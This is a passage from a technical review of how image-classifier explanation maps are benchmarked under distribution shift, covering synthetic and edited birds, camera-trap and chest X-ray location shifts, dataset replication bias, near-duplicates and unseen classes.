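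The benchmark also has an overall score, which averages correctness with two other groups of tests. LIME gets only about 0.3, but this is a poor measure of LIME. Hesse and colleagues treat its output as a yes-or-no mask with no ranking, so it scores zero on the two groups that need a ranking. On the remaining group, which tests whether the map finds all the relevant parts and no others, LIME gets 0.86 to 0.91. Small gaps in the overall score also mean little, because retraining a network changed the score by up to 0.039.

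### Birds made by an image generator

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) wanted pictures that existing bird classifiers could handle, so for *SUB* they used the image generator FLUX to make birds from CUB with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. When they simply prompted FLUX for that bird, it tended to produce an ordinary blue jay.

Their solution was to generate two pictures together. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to draw. Both pictures start from the same random noise, and at each step the generator predicts the noise to remove from each. Where the predictions $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon'_i$ are close, both pictures use the average:

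$$\bar\epsilon_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon_i + \epsilon'_i) & \text{if } |\epsilon_i - \epsilon'_i| \le q \\ \epsilon_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold q starts high enough to average everything and falls until the pictures develop independently. Bader and colleagues then discard the helper picture. They made 500 pictures for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. They then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to select the 50 from each combination with the highest confidence that the new attribute was present. After people checked the pictures further, SUB had 38,400 pictures covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

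SUB tests concept bottleneck models, which list a bird's attributes before naming its species. The list serves as the explanation, so "blue crown" should disappear from it and "yellow crown" should appear. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Same attributes on CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
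| Concept bottleneck, one network per attribute | 0.39 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model of this kind found the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is a little harsh because the new attribute is always present, so a model that rarely reports any attribute scores near zero on it and near 100% on the old one, as the second row shows. The first row is more damaging because that model still reported the old attribute in 48.4% of pictures, which suggests that it recognises the species and reports the usual attributes.

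Researchers could test attribution maps the same way. If a model predicts a yellow crown, the map for "yellow crown" should highlight the crown. But SUB doesn't edit existing photographs, so its images have no unedited originals, and researchers can pair them with CUB photographs only by species.

Other researchers use generators to test maps directly. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) takes the patches that a map ranks highest and has Stable Diffusion repaint them to match the class that the classifier ranked second. If the map found the right patches, repainting them should easily switch the classifier's prediction. The metric repaints at most half of the picture, because beyond that the generator often adds another object. This could also happen with smaller areas, and the classifier would then respond to the new object rather than to the loss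 of the old evidence.

Many newer tests evaluate explanations given in words or concepts. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) edits the things that a model's written explanation mentions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *OCCAM* (2026) paints over a concept, such as an animal's ears, and measures how much the predicted class's logit falls, using 15,380 pictures per network.

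### From a known edit to a known explanation

Contrary to the argument for these designs, builders don't know the right explanation just because they made the change. They know what changed in the picture, whereas a faithful map shows what the classifier used. Suppose a researcher moves a duck from a pond to a lawn. If the classifier's confidence in "duck" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, a map of the original should mark the water. If confidence stays at 0.90, the classifier may never have used the water. The researcher has to check the classifier's response to distinguish these cases, because the edit is the same in both.

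*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a model can ignore a watermark planted in its training data, even one that matches the labels perfectly, because it can learn the labels from the rest of the picture. To prevent this, the paper reassigns the labels so that the original features predict them poorly, then adds a watermark that predicts them well, so a model that still scores high must be using the watermark.

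When two features already compete, the model's answers can show which one dominates. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does this with pictures in which the two features point to different classes. For example, if a classifier trained on pictures of ducks on water and gulls on sand calls 80% of ducks on sand "gull", the background dominates on average, though the bird may still determine the answer in a particular picture.

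BAM passes this test well for its two classifiers, whose accuracy collapsed only when the relevant pixels were removed. The case for its input dependence rate is weaker. That measure assumes that the dog matters less to the scene classifier than the scene behind it, so removing the dog should raise the classifier's confidence. The paper's text gives 86.7% as the share of pictures where confidence rose, but the results table lists that figure for the object classifier and 79.5% for the scene classifier. Confidence hardly changed in the remaining pictures, so a perfect method need not score 100%.

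Yang and Kim also computed dog-shaped patches that leave a classifier's outputs almost unchanged, and counted an error when a map's average score in the patch's region changed by more than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the patch much higher scores in over 80% of pictures. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the patch. If half of the patch raises a logit by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, a correct map has positive scores on one half. Yang and Kim counted only positive scores, so a correct map could fail their test.

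Measuring how a classifier responds when one part is removed can miss redundant evidence. Suppose its confidence in a species is 0.90 on the whole bird, 0.88 without the beak, 0.87 without the tail and 0.10 without both. Removing one part at a time suggests that neither matters much, although the classifier needs at least one of them to stay confident. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, holds that synthetic data can provide ground truth for fidelity when they encode exactly one rationale. FunnyBirds doesn't meet that condition because several different sets of parts can each be enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. Another of their tests allows for redundant evidence by requiring only that the map cover one sufficient set of parts.

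### Seams, generator traces and edits that spread

A pasted object often has rough edges and a rim of its old background. In BAM, these seams can't help a classifier tell the classes apart, because every training picture has one. ImageNet-9 uses Mixed-Same as the control because its pictures have the same kind of seams as Mixed-Rand. Removing an object also leaves traces. A network trained only on cut-out foregrounds reached about 23% accuracy on pictures with the foreground removed, where chance is 11%, apparently because the size of the filled box was related to the class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds as controls, so a result that holds on all three is unlikely to come from one choice of fill.

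Image generators make smoother joins but introduce their own biases. Xiao and colleagues avoided them because a generator may have learned to fill gaps on flowers with insects, so an edit meant to remove an insect could put one back. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tests for such biases by remaking all its edited pictures with a very different generator, and its main findings held up.

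Another control is to run a picture through the editor without asking for a change, as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.90 on a photograph, 0.82 on this unedited output and 0.60 after the editor recolours the crown. The editor alone accounts for 0.08 of the total 0.30 drop, so it is better to compare the recoloured picture with the unedited output than with the photograph.

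*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines programs that detect AI-made images. It fills regions with pixels from a matching source image, because repainting them with a generator would add the traces these programs look for.

Edits can also spread beyond their target. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by outlining the intended region, aligning the two pictures, and requiring enough change inside the outline and little outside. This check can't catch unwanted changes inside the outline, such as reshaping the crown while recolouring it. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, penalises any unrequested change to the edited object's colour, shape, size or action.

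Volunteers recognised the intended species in SUB's pictures more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but over 90% of the time for only ten. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because a yellow crown is yellow on any bird. It is a serious problem for a paired comparison, though, since the bird may have changed along with the crown. Newer generators may not solve this problem. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) compared its own editing method with recent commercial editors and found that the commercial editors made plausible pictures but often altered eye-catching regions instead of the requested attribute.

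Editing one attribute should sometimes change others too. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. Turning a male cardinal into a female should change its colour. A benchmark's builder has to decide whether to count these changes as part of the edit, because the expected explanation map depends on that choice.

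FunnyBirds avoids most of these problems, but its cartoon birds don't look like photographs. Hesse and colleagues found that using real backgrounds and textured parts left their results largely unchanged, but they still recommend also testing on natural images. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy artificial test will probably fail harder ones. That seems reasonable for a method like Guided Backprop, which outlined the dog whether or not the dog mattered to the prediction. The argument is less convincing for Grad-CAM, whose low scores on FunnyBirds may be due to the small size of the parts. Its coarse grid would be better suited to a bird that fills the frame. Testing on photographs of the same species from another source would settle some of these doubts, but other differences between the photographs would be uncontrolled.

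## The same task from another source, and the pitfalls of realistic shifts

A related counterpart, such as photographs of the same species from another source, has no seams or generator traces that could explain a fall in the score. There is also evidence that altered copies are a poor substitute. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten algorithms that predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled OOD data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD test sets. Most did well on synthetic corruptions such as noise but generally failed on natural shifts. The study did not test explanation maps, but its results give reason to doubt that an explanation method that works on noisy copies will also work on photographs from a new camera.

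### Three meanings of "realistic"

Researchers often call such shifts realistic, which can mean that the images look like photographs, that nobody staged them, or that each kind of image is as common in the test set as it will be in use. A dataset can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

The birds in SUB look like photographs, but they are generated, and some have uncommon features, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The images in ImageNet-R, a collection of stylised versions of ImageNet classes, often don't look realistic. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) shows two of them, a cartoon king penguin and a toy cheeseburger. Whoever drew the penguin presumably didn't draw it for a benchmark, so the picture might still count as unstaged.

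Camera traps, left in the wild for passing animals to trigger, meet the second condition well. *WildIng* (2026) lists the visual problems in Terra Incognita, a camera-trap collection from the southwestern United States. They include poor light at night, motion blur, animals hidden by plants and animals almost touching the lens. *WildIng* also uses pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, an African collection, but only those that show a single animal and in which an animal detector was more than 70% confident. These animals weren't staged, but the selection removes herds and barely visible animals, so a classifier's average score on this set isn't a reliable guide to how it would do on a ranger's raw pictures.

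How often each species appears in deployment also depends on place and season. A test set that matches the mix of species in a valley in June may not match it in January. Anyone who claims this kind of realism should name the place and the period.

### Camera traps at a new location

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, built a collection of camera-trap images to test whether a classifier that learned animals at a handful of locations recognises them at new ones, where the background and lighting differ. The classifier did poorly at the new locations. A camera trap stays in one spot, so a network can learn to associate a certain branch with coyotes, and that branch is missing at the next location. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used the collection to test explanations. They took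 ten classes at four locations, trained a ResNet-50 on three locations and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each location in turn.

They compared three ways of training. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) lowers the average error over all training pictures. GroupDRO gives more weight to the location where the network is doing worst. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that support the same decision rule at every training location. Li and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for each network and calculated insertion scores on a blurred canvas, with the logit of the correct class normalised to 1 so that they could compare networks. Averaged over the four locations, the results were:

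| Training | Insertion, in-distribution | Insertion, new location | Gap | Accuracy, new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 | 46.1% |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 | 43.2% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 | 47.6% |

The scores fell at every location for all three. Li and colleagues conclude that explanations are not robust to OOD data, and show maps that highlight tree branches even when the network classifies the animal correctly. But if the network used the branches, a map that highlights them is faithful, and the flaw is in the network.

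The insertion scores have other possible causes too. The standard network misclassified more than half of the pictures at a new location, and a wrong prediction can lower the score for the correct class even if the map is good. The paper also doesn't state whether the in-distribution scores come from pictures the network trained on or from the 20% that Li and colleagues held back. If they come from training pictures, part of the gap is due to the network having seen those pictures before, not to the change in location.

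If the normalisation simply divides by the logit on the full picture, it could give different scores to two networks that behave identically. Suppose the logit for "coyote" goes from 1 to 2 to 4 as the picture appears. Division gives 0.25, 0.50 and 1. Adding 4 to every class's logit leaves all the confidences unchanged, but division now gives 0.625, 0.75 and 1.

Two details in Li and colleagues' paper need correcting. The text gives GroupDRO's drop as 20.8%, but the scores in the table give 19.5%. The text also lists about 11,000 pictures for Terra Incognita and about 25,000 for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs. Yu and colleagues list 24,330 for Terra Incognita and 10,729 for VLCS, so Li and colleagues probably swapped the two. The accuracies in the table come from an earlier study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, so they are from different training runs than the explanation scores.

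### A small gap or a high score

IRM has the smallest gap between familiar and new locations, but it also has the lowest score at new locations, where GroupDRO has the highest. In their supplement, Li and colleagues point out that IRM's smaller drop comes with a much lower in-distribution score. A small gap doesn't show that a network's maps are good, since a network whose maps scored 0.30 everywhere would have no gap even though its maps were poor.

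The level, meaning the score at the new location, matters more to someone who has to read a map there. The gap is useful for another purpose, since it measures how far a test on familiar pictures overstates the result elsewhere. A benchmark should report both, and preferably for each location. These are the insertion scores at the new location, with the gap in brackets:

| Training | Location 100 | Location 38 | Location 43 | Location 46 |
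|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.517 (0.244) | 0.644 (0.136) | 0.614 (0.192) | 0.560 (0.223) |
| GroupDRO | 0.678 (0.048) | 0.578 (0.160) | 0.608 (0.130) | 0.525 (0.241) |
| IRM | 0.489 (0.086) | 0.651 (0.094) | 0.438 (0.101) | 0.500 (0.089) |

The supplement gives 0.687 for GroupDRO at Location 100, but the main paper gives 0.678, and only the latter reproduces the published average. GroupDRO's lead over standard training comes entirely from this location, and it trails at the other three. IRM ranks last on average but first at Location 38. Four locations are too few to settle which training method gives the best maps, especially because any two runs share two training locations.

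### No partner for the single picture

Li and colleagues stress that natural shifts, unlike added noise, offer no one-to-one mapping between original and shifted images. For example, a photo of a coyote at Location 46 has no counterpart from Location 38 showing the same animal in the same pose.

Their way around this is to create partners by blending. The method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), takes two training pictures of the same class from different locations, $x$ and $x'$, and mixes them in proportion τ. It then trains the network so that the map g of the blend resembles the blend of the two maps:

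$$g\big(\tau x + (1-\tau)x'\big) \approx \tau\, g(x) + (1-\tau)\, g(x')$$

Networks trained this way averaged 0.644 on insertion and 53.0% on accuracy at new locations, better than all the methods they were compared with. Li and colleagues report no in-distribution insertion score for DRE, so its gap is unknown.

They also use the difference between the two sides of this formula as a test of explanations, which is harder to defend. If a blend has a faint coyote on the left and a clear one on the right, the network may recognise the class from the clear one alone. A faithful map would then mark only that animal and fail the test. There is a hint of this problem in their results, where CGC, a rival training method, had the second most consistent maps on Terra Incognita by this test but the lowest insertion score, 0.298.

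### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Hospitals have the same problem with higher stakes, and some researchers hope that a saliency map will warn the doctor when a classifier is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The study covered 12 findings, such as pneumonia, at NIH and in Hanoi, but only eight at Stanford, which had no labels for the other four. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each X-ray and finding.

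Their measure, anatomical enrichment, tests a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. It is the share of the map's attribution that lies in the chest region divided by the share of the picture that the region covers. If the chest fills half the picture and gets 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the picture gets 1.

Chapagai and colleagues predicted in advance that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that false alarms would have less concentrated maps than correct ones, and that adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence would help detect errors at new hospitals.

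Support for the first was mixed. The DenseNet's enrichment hardly changed across all findings combined, but it fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. The combined comparison hid these drops because each hospital had a different mix of findings. The ViT's enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others.

For the other two hypotheses, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A useless score gets 0.5. The margin in the table is the distance between the classifier's output and the threshold for raising an alarm, so it stands for confidence. The last row shows what enrichment added to a detector built on confidence measures and fitted at NIH:

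| DenseNet-121 | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness was reversed there. Among alarms of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so the detector had learned at NIH to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi still brought no reliable improvement for alarms. There was no useful gain with the ViT either, and for both networks the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any hospital with the detector from NIH.

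There is a mathematical reason to expect little from these maps. The DenseNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing each logit. If $M_c(u,v)$ is the Grad-CAM map for class c, apart from a constant factor and before negative values become zero, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the logit and $b_c$ a constant. The map spreads out the same evidence that the logit adds up, so it isn't a second opinion. It could still have been informative about where the evidence lies. But a confident false alarm for pneumonia also rests on something in the chest, and a faithful map will mark it there.

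The study therefore shows that a plausible map is a poor guarantee of a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the maps became less faithful. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map, and some findings were rare (Stanford had ten X-rays with lesions). They also didn't observe radiologists using the maps.

### Older warnings from medical imaging

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) had tested a related assumption, that a network does badly on new data because it relies on the wrong part of the image. Its first experiment used artificial pictures of one or two crosses. The network had to tell one cross from two, but during training a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer. In the validation pictures, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to rely on the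 box and classified the validation pictures exactly backwards. Training methods that pushed the attribution away from the box also improved the results.

On real X-rays, the link largely disappeared. Viviano and colleagues built tasks in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera view during training, then changed that correlation in the test data. Methods that used expert markings of the relevant region improved accuracy, but networks whose maps agreed better with the experts did not consistently do better on the new data. They suggest that the cause of a failure may not always lie in a particular part of the image. If one hospital's scanner gives every lung a slightly different contrast, a network can use that contrast inside the lung, and its map will still highlight the region a doctor would mark.

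*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) nevertheless takes plausible maps from seven methods as evidence that its chest X-ray classifier relies on anatomy rather than dataset quirks. The maps could at most rule out quirks outside the marked regions, such as a hospital's text label in a corner.

### Many differences at once

Two hospitals differ in more than their scanners. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols, institutions, patient populations and collection periods as sources of variation between medical datasets. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the median age among patients whose age was recorded was 48 at NIH, 62 at Stanford and 52 in Hanoi. The X-rays passed through the patient from back to front in all the Hanoi images, but from front to back in 38% of the NIH images.

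The labels also differed. NIH's came from a program that searched written reports, and Hanoi's came from the consensus of five radiologists. The DenseNet had a higher AUROC on the Hanoi images (0.893) than on the in-distribution NIH images (0.829), which Chapagai and colleagues attribute to the cleaner labels. A classifier can thus seem to improve at a new hospital because the labels there are better. Labels can vary even for the same images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares label sources for 650 cases, and the share with the highest of three label values for pleural effusion ranges from 14.2% to 20.9% depending on the source.

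*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that a camera-trap classifier's accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, both because the backgrounds are new and because some species were missing from the training data. A single accuracy figure for the region can't separate these two causes.

The usual remedy is to match the two collections on whatever details were recorded. A researcher could compare the X-rays from Hanoi only with NIH X-rays taken in the same direction. Suppose insertion scores at two camera locations are 0.70 and 0.50 overall, but 0.72 and 0.62 for daytime pictures alone. The gap halves, so darkness or something that comes with it, such as nocturnal species, probably matters. If darkening copies of the familiar daytime pictures to the same degree produces a similar drop, darkness itself is the more likely cause. Unrecorded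 differences will remain, so the result should be reported for that pair of collections and not for "hospital shift" in general.

### Classes that don't line up

Two collections for the same task rarely have the same list of classes. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) makes this mismatch part of the test by using images from a new region whose species only partly overlap with those of the training region. Most benchmarks instead map the classes of one collection to those of the other, and mistakes in that mapping look just like effects of the shift.

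Khaitan and Banerjee publish such a table for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the counterpart. It covers only seven of the ten classes, leaving out aeroplanes, horses and ships, and it counts tractors as trucks. All the birds come from two TinyImageNet classes and all the deer from one, so classes with the same name may contain different kinds of animal. Khaitan and Banerjee's measure of how well a network keeps classes apart was 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on TinyImageNet. They attribute the drop to the shift, but some of it may come from having different classes to keep apart.

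The problem would be worse for an explanation benchmark. If the network classifies the tractor as an automobile, the benchmark counts an error that isn't clearly one. If the benchmark uses a map for "truck" regardless of the prediction, there is no standard for which parts of a tractor a good map should mark.

The remedy is to drop doubtful classes from both datasets and recalculate the in-distribution score on the remaining classes. *From Adults to Children* keeps only the five labels that its adult and child collections share. Chapagai and colleagues dropped hernia, which had no counterpart elsewhere, and merged the NIH classes "mass" and "nodule" into "lesion". Merging classes also requires a rule for choosing a map, because the network can produce one for each original class. Chapagai and colleagues used the map for whichever class exceeded its own threshold by more.

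### Pictures chosen by different people

A careful copy of a test set can be harder than the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, from a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. Classifiers were still less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

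They split the drop into three parts, and the same split works for an average explanation score. Write A for the average on a set of pictures, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the much larger populations from which they came:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the second is a real difference between the populations, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new pictures, chance accounts for about a point at most. Tuning is also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the newest networks most, but the order of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Inventors of explanation methods also tune their settings on familiar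 pictures, so a benchmark with enough methods would allow the same check on insertion scores.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that a picture shows its class. They used only about ten annotators per picture, so their measurements were noisy. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality check and the new candidates had not, so a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to luck.

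Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads each time, you will keep about one in 1,000 of the fair coins. Their record matches that of the first pile, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose selection frequencies follow a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in the original set and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which leans lower, among the candidates. If n annotators rate each picture, the matched set has the distribution

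$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}$$

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, the matched set is only 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 annotators, it is 91% like the original.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new annotators rate each picture. The original pictures averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

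The same bias would arise if a benchmark builder matched two bird collections using volunteers' ratings of how clearly each bird shows. The counterparts would be harder than their ratings suggest, so the classifier would be less confident and the insertion scores would be lower, even with no change in the quality of the maps. Using more raters reduces the bias. The builder can measure how much remains by collecting new ratings after the matching, as long as the builder doesn't use them to select pictures again.

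### Near-duplicates

Some collections contain several images of the same subject. The full NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. If a patient's X-rays are in both the training set and the test set, the network may score well partly because it has seen that chest before. Chapagai and colleagues therefore split the collection by patient. They couldn't do this for Hanoi, because its test set has no patient identifiers, so they treated each X-ray as a separate patient.

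Camera traps often take several nearly identical frames of one visit. Splitting a location's pictures at random can put neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets. That raises the in-distribution score and makes the drop in score at a new location look larger than it is.

Pictures that appear in both the training set and the counterpart have the opposite effect. Suppose the true gap in insertion scores is 0.20, but a tenth of the counterpart pictures are copies of training pictures and score like them. The measured gap is then 0.18. Recht and colleagues drew their new CIFAR-10 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original pictures came from, so checking for copies is essential in a design like theirs.

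Where records exist, splitting by patient, animal visit or photographer prevents most of the problem. Where they don't, a program can find the most similar pairs, for example with the LPIPS measure that Mukhoti and colleagues use, and a person can check them. This works poorly for camera traps, because every picture from one camera has the same background and looks like a near-duplicate. Time stamps are a better guide there.

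### Pictures the network may have seen before

Few networks are trained from scratch. Li and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and Chapagai and colleagues also used ImageNet training as the starting point for their two networks. "Unfamiliar" therefore means unfamiliar relative to the last stage of training. A ResNet-50 that was never trained on images from Location 46 may still have learned a good deal about what coyotes look like from ImageNet.

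ImageNet at least has a known list of pictures, but some of the networks in *ODP-Bench* start from CLIP, which learned from a huge number of pictures and captions from the web. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures came from Flickr and have been public since 2019. A model trained on a later web crawl could have seen them, perhaps with captions that name the class. A small gap would then be weak evidence that its maps hold up on new pictures. Such exposure can also defeat the purpose of tests with unseen classes.

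Where the pretraining collection is public, the builder can search it for the counterpart pictures and report scores with and without the matches. Otherwise, comparing networks trained from different starting weights may help. For several collections, Yu and colleagues trained the same two architectures from three sets of starting weights, one of them CLIP's, with five runs each. Scoring explanations on such networks would show whether the gap shrinks with web-scale pretraining. A smaller gap wouldn't prove that CLIP had seen the counterpart pictures, because it also learned from more varied pictures and may recognise more.

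The cleanest solution is to use pictures that can't have been in the crawl, such as images from hospital records that were never online or photographs taken after the model's training ended. But new photographs reintroduce the first pitfall, because cameras, habitats and photographic styles change over time. A benchmark builder can estimate that effect by also taking new pictures at the old locations.

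## Classes the model never learned

Unlike a photograph from a new hospital or camera, a complement counterpart has no correct label among the classifier's classes. A bird classifier shown a species missing from its list will still output one of the listed species, and an explanation method will produce a map for that prediction. Researchers have to decide what the map should explain before they can score it.

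### Three things a map could explain

One option is to explain the class that the classifier predicts, even though it is wrong. If the classifier labels a sparrow species it never learned as a song sparrow, the map should show what led to "song sparrow". Faithfulness keeps its usual meaning, so insertion and deletion scores for the predicted class are still valid. Confidence is often lower than on learned species, so it is safer to scale each score between the best and worst that any ordering could reach, as Edin and colleagues do. The pointing game can't be used because the image contains no song sparrow to mark.

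The correct explanation map depends on what caused the mistake. Regmi (2026), in *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, distinguishes unseen pictures with a misleading background from those with features resembling a learned class. Suppose a classifier labels both a boat on a lake and an unlearned duck "waterbird". If it relied on the water for the boat and the bill for the duck, a faithful map would mark the water in the first picture and the bill in the second.

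Alternatively, the tester can choose the class. This suits image-level pairs in which an editor has swapped a mallard for an unlearned duck, because the maps for both pictures can then show what supports "mallard". But the model's confidence in "mallard" may be tiny in the edited picture. If revealing the bill raises it from 0.001 to 0.002, the odds double but the insertion curve hardly moves, so good and bad maps get almost the same score. The mallard's logit minus the average of all the logits is a better measure, since it rises by about 0.7 if the other logits stay the same. The tester should also fix the rule for choosing the class in advance, for example the nearest relative among the learned species, to avoid picking whichever class makes the method look best.

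A map can also explain the classifier's uncertainty, because attribution methods work on any single number that a network computes, including the entropy of its confidences. *Heatmap Based Out of Distribution Detection* (Hornauer, 2023) uses a second model to draw a heatmap of in-distribution and OOD regions, then computes the OOD detection score from that heatmap. The heatmap may be useful, but it doesn't necessarily show what the classifier used, since it comes from a different model.

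For an uncertainty map, the insertion and deletion curves should track uncertainty instead of confidence. Masking is a bigger problem here than usual. Removing an unfamiliar bird should lower the classifier's uncertainty, but the hole left in the image may keep it just as high. A fairer test would replace the bird with a species the classifier has learned and check whether the uncertainty falls, though this brings back the side effects of editing.

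The choice of uncertainty measure matters too. Some classifiers have an extra output, the background class, which they learn from a varied collection of other pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that in an ideally trained classifier of this kind, the highest confidence in any learned class is a product:

$$\max_k p(k \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\cdot \max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in})$$

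Here p(in | x) is the probability that picture x is in-distribution, and the other factor is the confidence in the best class if it is. A product of 0.45 could come from 0.5 × 0.9, for a picture that may be out-of-distribution but otherwise looks clearly like a robin, or from 0.9 × 0.5, for a picture that is probably in-distribution but could show a robin or a wren. A map of the product mixes these two kinds of doubt, whereas a map for the background class explains only the doubt about whether the picture is in-distribution.

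For an ordinary classifier, the predicted class is the most sensible class for the map to explain because it is the answer the user sees. If the system rejects unfamiliar pictures, the map should explain the rejection instead.

### One picture, several models

An early experiment turned the pairing round. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, kept the picture fixed and changed the model. They took clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and compared the maps of a model trained on that collection with the maps of three models trained on other things: handwritten digits (MNIST), birds and dogs, and ImageNet. The table gives structural similarity first and then Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over 190 examples, for four of the 15 methods:

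| Method | Digit model | Birds-versus-dogs model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 / −0.01 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.01 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |

The maps looked alike, but most methods ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Part of the resemblance probably comes from the black background that fills much of each Fashion-MNIST picture. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero on any model, so every map shows the garment's outline. Maps from an untrained network would show how much similarity the outline alone produces.

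A digit model can only classify a shirt as a digit, so a faithful map of its prediction should differ from the clothing model's map. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that the maps were wrong. The ImageNet comparison is also harder to interpret than the other two, because that model had a different architecture and ImageNet has classes for T-shirts and sandals. Still, a map that neatly outlines a shirt is not evidence that the model learned to recognize shirts.

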